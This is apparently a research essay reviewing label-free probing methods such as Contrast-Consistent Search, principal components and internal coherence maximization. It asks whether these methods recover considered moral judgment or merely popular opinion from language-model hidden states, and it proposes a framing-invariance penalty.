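The first two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so CCS can sort questions into two groups without revealing which group means "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one, but measuring accuracy requires labels. They also describe a way to decide without labels, if the model understands "and". Suppose the statements "kicking a dog for fun is wrong" and "taking a dog for a walk is wrong" fall into different groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains this combined statement is the false one.

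Choosing the sign of a moral probe is a small problem because a researcher can label a few acts, such as kicking a dog, on which popular opinion and reflective judgment agree. These labels settle the sign without favouring either.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, none of them about morality, including product reviews, news topics, story endings and general knowledge. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on the correct labels. CCS also needed little data, and sometimes did well with a single contrast pair.

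One test of CCS put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unusual text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate the false answers, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. Either way, CCS could recover information that the model's answers did not reflect. A moral probe would need the same ability if a model represented considered judgments but answered with popular ones.

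A CCS probe fitted to one dataset often worked about as well on others. This suggests fitting the probe to questions of fact and then applying it to moral questions, which would require no moral labels. The results would show which moral statements, if any, the model represents in the way it represents true factual statements.

CCS can only work if the model evaluates the completed answer as it processes the text. Moral questions are harder still because there are two candidates for the right answer. Most people say that eating factory-farmed pork is not wrong, while careful judges may say that it is. Both groups answer consistently and confidently across a set of questions, so a direction that followed either one perfectly would have zero loss.

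### The direction of greatest variation

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, known as the top principal component. Schramowski and colleagues found their moral direction in BERT this way. Burns and colleagues applied the method to contrast pairs. After subtracting the averages, they computed the difference dᵢ between the "Yes" and "No" vectors for each question i, then found the vector v of length one that maximizes

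(v·d₁)² + (v·d₂)² + … + (v·dₙ)².

The sign of v·dᵢ gives the answer to question i, again up to an overall choice of sign.

Both texts in a pair are about the same promise and the same friend, so taking the difference cancels much of what they share. This may be why such a simple method was 70.1% accurate, only about one percentage point below CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance, and that its consistency term may not be very important.

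The principal-component method selects features by salience, meaning how strongly they show in the hidden states. Only the way the pairs are built ties it to truth or morality. If popular opinion causes more variation than anything else in the differences between paired hidden states, the top component will mostly track popular opinion.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to human wellbeing. The researchers used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, whose labels are about pleasantness. In one pair of situations, someone eats an apple that looks sweet but tastes sour, or a laundry detergent pod with the same result. The researchers used a language model to turn each situation into a vector, then found the top principal component of the vectors.

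With an embedding model from OpenAI, this one component picked the more pleasant situation 73.9% of the time. BERT-large had reached 74.6% after training on all the labels. When Freire and colleagues kept 300 components and used the labels to weight them, accuracy rose to 81.84%.

For the single component, the labels determined only which end meant "pleasant" and where to put the threshold. The examples also provided supervision because, as Freire and colleagues point out, the makers of the dataset chose them to isolate one concept. When situations differ mainly in how pleasant they are, pleasantness is likely to be the strongest pattern. If the examples were ordinary news stories, the same model's top component might represent topic or writing style instead.

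The result also comes from one of the better pairings of 14 models with five prompts. In one model family, the top component sometimes became less accurate as the models grew, although accuracy with 300 components never fell. A larger model may therefore contain more information about pleasantness without representing it along the most prominent direction.

When the work appeared on an online forum, one reader objected that the task has little to do with human values. The reader argued that it tests whether a model can predict the preferences of a very simple hedonist, who cares only about pleasure and pain, and that nobody had good reason to doubt a model could do this. One of the researchers replied that they preferred to measure the ability rather than assume it, and that larger models generally did better.

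The objection is right that the task measures pleasantness rather than moral judgment. A person may choose to sit with a dying relative instead of going to a party, even though a pleasantness score would rank the party higher. The experiment still shows that a direction found almost without labels can match a human ranking fairly well, but it provides no evidence that the method would find a moral verdict, let alone a considered one.

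*Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) had less success with a richer set of moral concepts. It compared ways of training sentence embeddings so that texts about the same moral theme, such as fairness or loyalty, end up close together. Training without labels did this poorly, and the paper concludes that labels are necessary to capture several moral themes at once. A single dimension from pleasant to unpleasant is probably much easier to find without labels.

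### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), uses a model's predictions instead of its hidden states. It starts with a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the assignment of "true" and "false" that is most coherent according to those predictions. A researcher could then fit an ordinary probe to the resulting labels.

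The score for a set of labels has two parts. The first, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label after seeing all the other claims with their labels:

P = Σ log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims).

The second part, I, counts contradictions, and the total score is U = αP − I, where α sets the balance between them.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims about harmlessness: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The claims in each pair contradict each other, so exactly one must be true. A model that has seen "honesty is more harmless" marked as true will assign a high probability to "correct code is more harmless" being true. Labeling the four claims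 false, true, false, true therefore scores well.

Without the second part of the score, labelling every claim "true" could also score well, since each label would be easy to guess from the rest. The search then proceeds in small steps:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the current ones.
3. Look for contradictions and replace the labels involved with the best-scoring consistent combination.
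4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), and gradually lower T so that the search becomes stricter.

The third step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50. At that value, using natural logarithms, raising the model's confidence in a single label from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 2.7 points to the score. A contradictory pair subtracts only 2 points, because the sum counts it once in each order, so maximising the score alone would often leave the contradiction in place.

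On a test of common misconceptions, models trained on ICM's labels were 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for models trained on the correct labels. For judging which of two chatbot answers was better, ICM reached 68.0%, while training on ordinary human labels gave 65.5%. Accuracy was no higher than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because a model would not infer that meaning from the word "better".

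In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later found that much simpler methods worked nearly as well. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between asking it directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Feeding the model's answers back as new examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83 to 100%. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished.

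They also noticed a problem with the test of misconceptions. Its rule for contradictions came from the correct answers. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if both were true or both were false. Once the model labeled one false answer correctly, the rule could determine the labels for several others. Someone who used ICM on moral questions could make a similar mistake. Suppose Anna and Beth commit the same careless act, but their children meet different fates. Requiring the same verdict for both women would add the researcher's own view about moral luck.

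### Internal coherence on moral questions

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on samples from the Commonsense Norm Bank and four parts of ETHICS. On the Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate in all four models they tried. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 67% when they asked the pretrained model directly and 96% when they used ICM.

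Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning that ICM can bring out. Their experiment measures accuracy as agreement with the crowd, so it shows that ICM can recover crowd verdicts without seeing them. It can't show whether the recovered concept is popular opinion or reflective judgment, because most of the commonsense items in ETHICS are uncontroversial. A method that found reflective judgments would score almost as well as one that found popular opinions.

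The lowest scores were on utilitarianism, where Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both reached 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But the task only requires judging pleasantness, and Freire and colleagues got 73.9% on it from a single principal component of an older model. The samples differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the question format or the search itself may have lowered the scores more than moral complexity did.

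Alizadeh and colleagues also tested statements about whether particular groups have, or should have, certain human rights. With ICM, the error rate for statements about the present world was 4.1%, down from 12% for the pretrained models. All the models made fewer errors when the statement contained "should". Some of the supposed errors may be correct answers, because the scoring appears to penalize a model for agreeing that people from a particular country face arbitrary arrest, even if they do. Without labels to show which question a researcher means, a small change in wording can turn a question about ideals into one about facts.

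### Coherence and reflective equilibrium

ICM looks rather like the method of reflective equilibrium. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) treat ICM and several related methods as searches for a set of answers that are jointly as predictable as possible, and describe reflective equilibrium as a possible end point of such a search.

They define the coherence of answers a₁, a₂ and so on as

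log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each answer has to follow from the earlier ones, whereas in ICM every answer supports every other. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have disagreed in the same way about reflective equilibrium, since some worry that mutually supporting judgments are merely circular.

If this comparison held fully, ICM would be a promising source of considered verdicts. Suppose a set of claims includes "eating factory-farmed pork is wrong" and "it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a minor pleasure". If the model predicts that people will apply the second claim consistently, labelling that claim "true" should raise the probability the model assigns to "true" for the first. The search might then label the first claim "true", even if most people would reject it at first.

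But the model may just as easily have learned that people who accept the general claim usually go on eating pork. The most predictable pair of labels would then be the popular, inconsistent one, and no rule against contradictions would exclude it unless the researcher had written one. The theory gives some reason to expect this. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best starting point for such a search is the model that most closely approximates the source of the correct answers, and they measure accuracy by agreement with that source. A language model approximates what people write, so coherence with it could favour reflective judgment only to the extent that people's writing does.

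Even a successful search would be closer to narrow than to wide reflective equilibrium, because it introduces no new facts or objections. A researcher could add arguments on both sides to the set of claims, but would then have to check whether different arguments led to different verdicts.

### Contrast-Consistent Search on harmful statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) come closest to a moral test of CCS in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They collected pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They completed each statement with both "Yes" and "No", giving four texts per pair. They then fitted CCS probes at every layer of 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

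In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with only 1.6% in the smaller models. Sadiekh and colleagues also measured whether accepting one statement went with rejecting its opposite. In the larger models, the results differed little between direct negations and looser opposites, but changed substantially when the meaningless string "ttt" replaced the word "not". The probes were evidently responding to negation and not just to the position of a word.

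These results are weak evidence about moral verdicts. Most people and most careful judges would reject the harmful statements, so the statements can't separate popular opinion from reflective judgment. Many of the harmful statements are also factually false, so a probe for factual truth would separate them from the safe ones without detecting anything moral. Sadiekh and colleagues' main consistency measure gives equally good scores to a model that accepts every safe statement and one that accepts every harmful statement, so consistency alone does not show which statements a model accepts.

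Their design is still a useful model for a moral experiment, because it compares a probe's outputs on related versions of the same statement. They used this comparison to evaluate finished probes, but it could also be part of the search.

### A penalty for following the framing

Hänni invites researchers to write down relations for other concepts and search for features that satisfy them. One example is utility, the value an agent places on outcomes. If a gamble gives outcome A with probability q and outcome B otherwise, its utility should equal q times the utility of A plus (1 − q) times the utility of B. A search could look for a direction with this property. Hänni had not run the experiment, and notes a serious limitation. The expected value of any quantity, such as the number of red cars, obeys the same rule and would fit as well as utility does.

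Reflective moral judgment might have a relation of its own. A fully considered verdict should not shift with the way a question is framed, but popular verdicts often do, as experiments with both philosophers and other people found. The following proposal, inferred from the work above, applies Hänni's idea to that difference. No published experiment appears to have tested it.

The researcher writes each moral question in two ways that describe the same facts. In the shark case, for instance, one version could mention the five swimmers whom Carl's noise will save, and the other the fisherman it will kill. She makes a contrast pair from each version and adds a third term to the CCS loss:

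λ × (p(x framed one way) − p(x framed another way))².

Here p is the probe's final output for the question, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a direction for popular opinion gives a 0.7 probability that Carl should make the noise in the first version and 0.4 in the second, the squared difference is 0.09. A direction that gives 0.8 both times has no penalty. The other two terms are still needed, because a probe that always output 0.5 would also have no penalty.

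For a linear probe with weights w, the difference between the two scores (before the sigmoid) is w·(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states for the two framings. The penalty therefore pushes the probe away from any direction along which framing moves the hidden state. This could help if framing moves the hidden state mostly along the direction for popular opinion. If the direction for reflective judgment is close to the one for popular opinion, the penalty will make the probe less sensitive to both.

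In CCS, Burns and colleagues subtract the averages separately for each prompt format, which could make the penalty useless. Suppose mentioning deaths makes the crowd harsher by the same amount on every question. Subtracting a separate average for each framing would remove exactly the shift that the researcher wants to penalize. She should instead average the "Yes" texts from both framings together, and do the same with the "No" texts.

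The penalty also has no effect on popular opinions that stay the same across framings. Most people may accept eating pork however the question is worded, in which case a direction for popular opinion incurs no penalty on that item. Suppose framing changes the popular answer by 0.3 on 50 of 1,000 questions and not at all on the others. The average squared difference is 0.0045. If the popular direction had an advantage of 0.01 in the ordinary CCS loss, λ would have to be above 2.2 for the search to select a direction unaffected by framing. Without labels, the researcher would have no obvious way to know this threshold.

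### What else would satisfy the penalty

Framing does not change many features other than reflective judgment, such as the number of people harmed. Carl's noise kills one fisherman in both versions of the story, so a probe that output "wrong" whenever someone died would be consistent and confident, and would have no framing penalty. Any fixed fact about a case can satisfy all three terms if the model represents whether "Yes" or "No" matches that fact. A prejudice that people hold under every framing would also satisfy them.

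Labels for agreement items, on which the crowd and careful judges give the same verdict, can exclude some of these alternatives. For example, kicking a dog harms no person, so a probe that counted only harmed people would classify it as acceptable, though everyone judges it wrong. Hänni notes that labelled examples can be added to this kind of search as extra constraints. Constraints from agreement items do not favour the crowd over careful judges.

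A count of those hurt that included animals would be harder to rule out. It would match the considered verdicts assumed for all four acts in the contrast dataset: kicking the dog and eating factory-farmed pork are wrong, while walking the dog and eating a deer that a car had already killed are permissible. To separate this count from moral judgment, a researcher needs acts that careful judges condemn although they hurt nobody, such as breaking a promise to someone who has died.

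She could also add relations that require the verdict to change. A considered verdict should normally be harsher when someone causes an injury on purpose than when the same injury is an accident, even though the number of people injured is the same. A term that rewarded a higher probability of "wrong" for the deliberate version would penalize a probe that only tracked the number of injuries. But this relation is itself a moral judgment, and each one she adds makes the method depend more on her own views. Still, a single relation can apply to thousands of cases and is easier for others to inspect than thousands of separate labels.

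The confidence term creates another difficulty. People may remain divided about Carl after careful thought, but the loss still rewards a firm answer that is the same in both framings. If the researcher knew which cases were like this, she could leave them out, or drop the confidence term for them and accept an answer near 0.5.

A contrast dataset would test the proposal directly. The researcher would run CCS on one set of topics with and without the framing penalty, then compare how often each probe matched the considered verdict on divergence items from other topics. She should also run a third search that penalizes differences between neutral rewordings, which change the text but not people's verdicts. If that search improved the match just as much, the benefit would come from making the probe less sensitive to wording in general, not from the difference between popular and reflective judgment.

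## Why label-free methods can still return popular opinion

Removing the labels keeps the annotators' mistakes out of the probe's training data, but the model may still represent the concept the annotators used. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) accepts any direction that gives confident and opposite answers to the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question. Popular moral opinion meets that condition about as well as reflective judgment does, so the result depends largely on which is represented more strongly in the hidden states.

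### Every yes-or-no feature fits the loss

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that few features in a language model are likely to be consistent in the way truth is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any feature that sorts questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss.

For the proof, let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, and let the probe output p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe's final answer, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h.

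The table applies this to the question "Is it wrong to eat factory-farmed pork?", assuming, as before, that most people accept eating it and careful judges reject it.

| What the probe detects | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would agree with the text | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not wrong |
| Whether careful judges would agree with the text | 1 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Whether the text says "Yes" to a question about food | 1 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

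For questions that aren't about food, the third probe would output 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". "Most people would call this wrong" flips under negation just as "this is wrong" does. Shares of opinion are consistent too, because if 10% of people call an act wrong, the other 90% don't.

Shares of opinion affect the confidence term in a way that can favour popular opinion. Suppose a probe's outputs equal the shares of people who would agree with each text. If the public splits 90 to 10 on a question about pork, the loss is 0.1², or 0.01. If careful judges split 60 to 40, the loss is 0.4², or 0.16. The loss is lower for whichever group is less divided, and thinking a question through sometimes leaves people more divided.

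A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Replacing both outputs with one minus their value, on any set of questions, reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, the consistency term is 0.01 before and after. The confidence term also stays at 0.01 in the corrected form that Farquhar and colleagues use, which treats outputs near 1 and near 0 alike.

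In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 acts are divergence items. If a probe gives the considered verdict on all 1,000, reversing its answers on those 100 produces a probe for popular opinion with exactly the same loss. More unlabelled questions would not help to choose between the two probes.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe cannot express most rules, and training may never find the ones it can express. CCS might still find truth or reflective judgment in practice, but its loss gives no reason to expect this, so only experiments can show whether it does.

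### Why prominent features win

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why CCS tends to find features that are prominent in the hidden states. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, after the usual subtraction of averages. Then

average of (X − Y)² = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY.

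The first two terms on the right are large when both texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. The left side is the variation that principal component analysis maximizes. A direction with large variation between "Yes" and "No" texts therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

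The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues fit this account. CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, although only CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

They also added distracting features to test whether the methods would detect those instead. In one test, the model read film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", and every prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the label-free methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The principal-component method sorted the prompts by their last word instead. Many CCS probes did the same, some perfectly, but others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

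### A character's opinion

Few real datasets contain stray words like "banana", but many contain opinions. In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. It then gave her opinion of the review, positive or negative at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's own sentiment poorly. A single mention of her opinion produced this effect in Chinchilla. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant, so Farquhar and colleagues repeated the opinion several times to get a similar effect.

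Popular moral opinion is close to an opinion that everyone shares. A moral version of the test would randomly add either "most people think this is wrong" or "most people think this is acceptable", and check whether a label-free probe's answers change with the added statement. This would detect a probe that follows a stated majority, but not one that follows opinions the model learned from its training text.

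Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the final answer, since the prompt contains both. Their third experiment, where the task was to choose the topic of a short text, avoids this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of that text. The examples in the prompt showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic when a text is about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The principal-component method mostly gave the correct topic.

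This third result is the most relevant to morality, because a reader has to infer Alice's answer from her outlook. It is also the least secure, because Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models, where CCS stayed accurate. They also found that a stated opinion often misled CCS, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

### Political stance, toxicity and arithmetic

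In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic material. Besides CCS and principal components, they tried prompts filled with the model's own earlier answers. They also trained probes on an easy task with known answers (which of two numbers is larger) and applied them to a harder one.

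One experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random.

| Feature of the chosen solution | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt agrees with its answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
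| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Someone's opinion was therefore much more distracting than style, even on problems with a definite answer. This is worrying for a moral probe because opinion, unlike style, is hard to match across items.

In two other tests, the distracting features were already in the data, and most methods returned a more prominent concept even when the prompt clearly asked for another. One test used public statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components still matched the political stance labels better. The other test used comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except the one that reuses the model's own answers matched the toxicity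 labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

The last test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this with a figure for relative confidence:

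(G/2) / (G/2 + P/2 + d²/4)

G is the variance of the mathematics scores, P is the variance of the political scores, and d is the difference between the two averages. The figure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 100% if every political claim gets the same score, in the middle of the mathematics scores. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, though some ranked the mathematics solutions well.

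A low figure can arise in two ways. CCS separated the mathematics from the politics, which made d large, while other methods treated political claims as ordinary factual questions. The online summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that the method reusing the model's answers marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A contrast dataset has to control for this political bias.

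The information was available in the hidden states. A supervised probe, trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims, performed well. Nothing in the label-free methods specified that this was the distinction the researchers wanted.

### Ensembles, mixtures and clusters

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining up to 256 probes, hoping that some would track the right concept, and mixing methods, for instance by adding the CCS loss on hard questions to an ordinary supervised loss on easy ones. In one version of the first approach, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. Both approaches helped on some tests, but no method was reliable on all of them. For example, ensembles of principal components avoided tracking political stance in the test of factual correctness,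 but not toxicity in the test on news comments.

Mixing would probably help less with morality. The answers to the easy number task don't depend on anyone's opinion. The moral equivalent is a set of labels for agreement items, which could steer the search away from punctuation or topic but not away from popular opinion.

Laurito and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy, cluster normalization. Suppose that replacing "No" with "Yes" moves the hidden state by u in prompts that end with "Banana" and by v in prompts that end with "Shed". CCS normally subtracts the average over the whole dataset, ½(u + v). This leaves ½(u − v) in the "Banana" prompts and −½(u − v) in the "Shed" prompts, so a probe can sort the prompts by their last word. Cluster normalization instead groups similar pairs and subtracts each group's own average. If the groups match the two words, this removes both u and v.

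The method forms the groups by averaging the two hidden states in each pair. Anything that flips between "Yes" and "No" cancels out, so the grouping should not depend on truth, which is left for the probe to find. The method was tested on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Usual accuracy | With clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
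| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The gains are large in three of the four cases, but they may not carry over to other settings. When Canavan and colleagues applied the method to mathematics problems with an agreeing professor, accuracy did not improve much.

Unlike a distracting random word, popular moral opinion flips between "Yes" and "No" just as truth does, so it cancels out of the averages and subtracting them does not remove it. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it attributes to someone else.

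A variant might do better, though no published experiment appears to have tried it. The researcher would use crowd labels to form the groups herself, then subtract each group's average to remove popular opinion. Suppose the difference between an item's "Yes" and "No" hidden states is Ca + Rb, where a and b are fixed vectors, C is 1 if the crowd calls the act wrong and −1 if not, and R is defined the same way for careful judges. Among acts that the crowd condemns, C is always 1, so subtracting the group's average removes a completely and leaves a multiple of b that separates acts careful judges condemn from acts they accept.

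This would work only if each group contained a fair number of divergence items, because otherwise almost none of b would remain. The crowd's verdict also varies in strength from act to act, so part of a would remain. Even with popular opinion removed, the search might find pleasantness or politics before reflective judgment.

### How many truth-like features a model holds

Burns conjectured in 2022 that language models of the time might represent little more than a rough version of what a human would say is true. If so, CCS could only have found human opinion about facts. Later models seem to represent more than this, since the study of role-playing models found separate directions for what people once believed and for what is true.

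He hoped that a much stronger model might represent only a few features with the same consistency, including its own view of a statement and its prediction of what humans would say. A researcher could find the direction for one feature with CCS, then list the others by searching for directions uncorrelated with it. The researcher would then need little evidence to identify the right one, since three yes-or-no facts can distinguish eight candidates and ten can distinguish 1,024.

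Burns suggested that on questions too hard for any human, a feature for human opinion should stay near 0.5, whereas the model's own view could be confident. One objection is that people who believe they have all the relevant facts are often sure of a wrong answer, and an accurate simulation of them would be just as sure. Burns answered that researchers can pick questions on which people have no opinion, which is a good answer for questions of fact.

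Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few candidates. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Combinations could add many more candidates. Suppose a model represents the right answers to questions on 20 topics along 20 separate directions. Keeping or reversing each direction and then adding them up would give about a million (2²⁰) combined directions, all consistent and confident.

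Twenty well-chosen labels, one per topic, would settle this example despite the large number of candidates. The type of evidence matters more than the amount. Choosing between popular opinion and reflective judgment requires carefully considered verdicts on divergence items, where the two disagree, and these are the hardest labels to get.

### When the target is moral judgment

Burns's test is weaker when applied to moral judgment instead of truth. People react to almost any act, including unfamiliar ones, so it is hard to find a moral question on which there is no popular opinion. Careful thought also tends to make people less sure. On a hard dilemma, the feature for reflective judgment might be near 0.5, and a rule that favoured the confident feature would select the wrong one.

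The target also changes when a probe looks for moral judgment instead of facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to confuse what a model knows with what some simulated person believes. For facts, a researcher can at least state the difference, since the person may be wrong about the world. But reflective moral judgment, as defined here, is itself what people would believe under better conditions, so a new consistency rule that excluded every simulated opinion would exclude the target along with popular opinion.

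Failures are also harder to notice with moral probes. Farquhar and colleagues could tell that their probes had tracked Alice's opinion because each film review was in fact positive or negative. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no correct labels exist, a label-free method can fail without anyone noticing. If a moral probe returns "acceptable" for eating pork, there may be no independent fact to check it against. The nearest substitute is a set of considered verdicts from people. These are the kind of labels the method was meant to avoid, although they are needed only for testing.

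### Where human bias returns

Popular opinion can first enter through the training text. Schramowski and colleagues note that BERT learned mainly from English-language books and Wikipedia, so its moral direction may reflect the views of a particular part of society. BERT scored having a gun negatively in every context they tried, as did the students they surveyed in Germany. They describe the direction as a reflection of the people who wrote the text, and say that such models do not indicate what is actually right or wrong.

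The results of label-free methods also depend on which items people choose. Schramowski and colleagues computed their direction from actions they had selected as positive, neutral or negative based on earlier results. It explained 25.64% of the variation, more than any other direction, but this depends on the selection. If the list is mostly clearly good and clearly bad acts, the strongest pattern is likely to be the difference that everyone already agrees on.

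The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of items. When Laurito and colleagues had Mistral-7B judge common claims, the principal-component method was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with one that said to avoid popular myths. Cluster normalization changed neither figure. Farquhar and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide which prompt elicits a model's knowledge. A researcher who picks the prompt, layer or method that best matches crowd labels has used those labels to choose which concept the probe finds, even though they never appear in the loss. Alizadeh and colleagues judged their label-free method by its agreement with crowd labels, so improving it by that measure would move it closer to crowd opinion.

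Researchers normally use labels to choose the sign of the direction too, which biases the result toward the crowd if those labels are crowd verdicts on the divergence items in the test. With 20 such items, a probe that guesses at random would appear to match the crowd on about 59% of them on average, because the researcher picks the better of two signs. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment on company texts by setting the sign using only the other topics, on which Alice was right. The choice of sign therefore could not hide whether a probe followed her on companies.

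Finally, a search without labels returns a list of numbers, and a person has to interpret and name the direction by looking at the texts that score high and low. The features for moral prompts in Liga's study mostly followed the word "morally", and the supposed direction for Alice's opinion may have detected only a repeated word. A direction that puts cruelty at one end and kindness at the other could be tracking popular opinion, reflective judgment or plain unpleasantness, but a researcher will naturally call it "moral".
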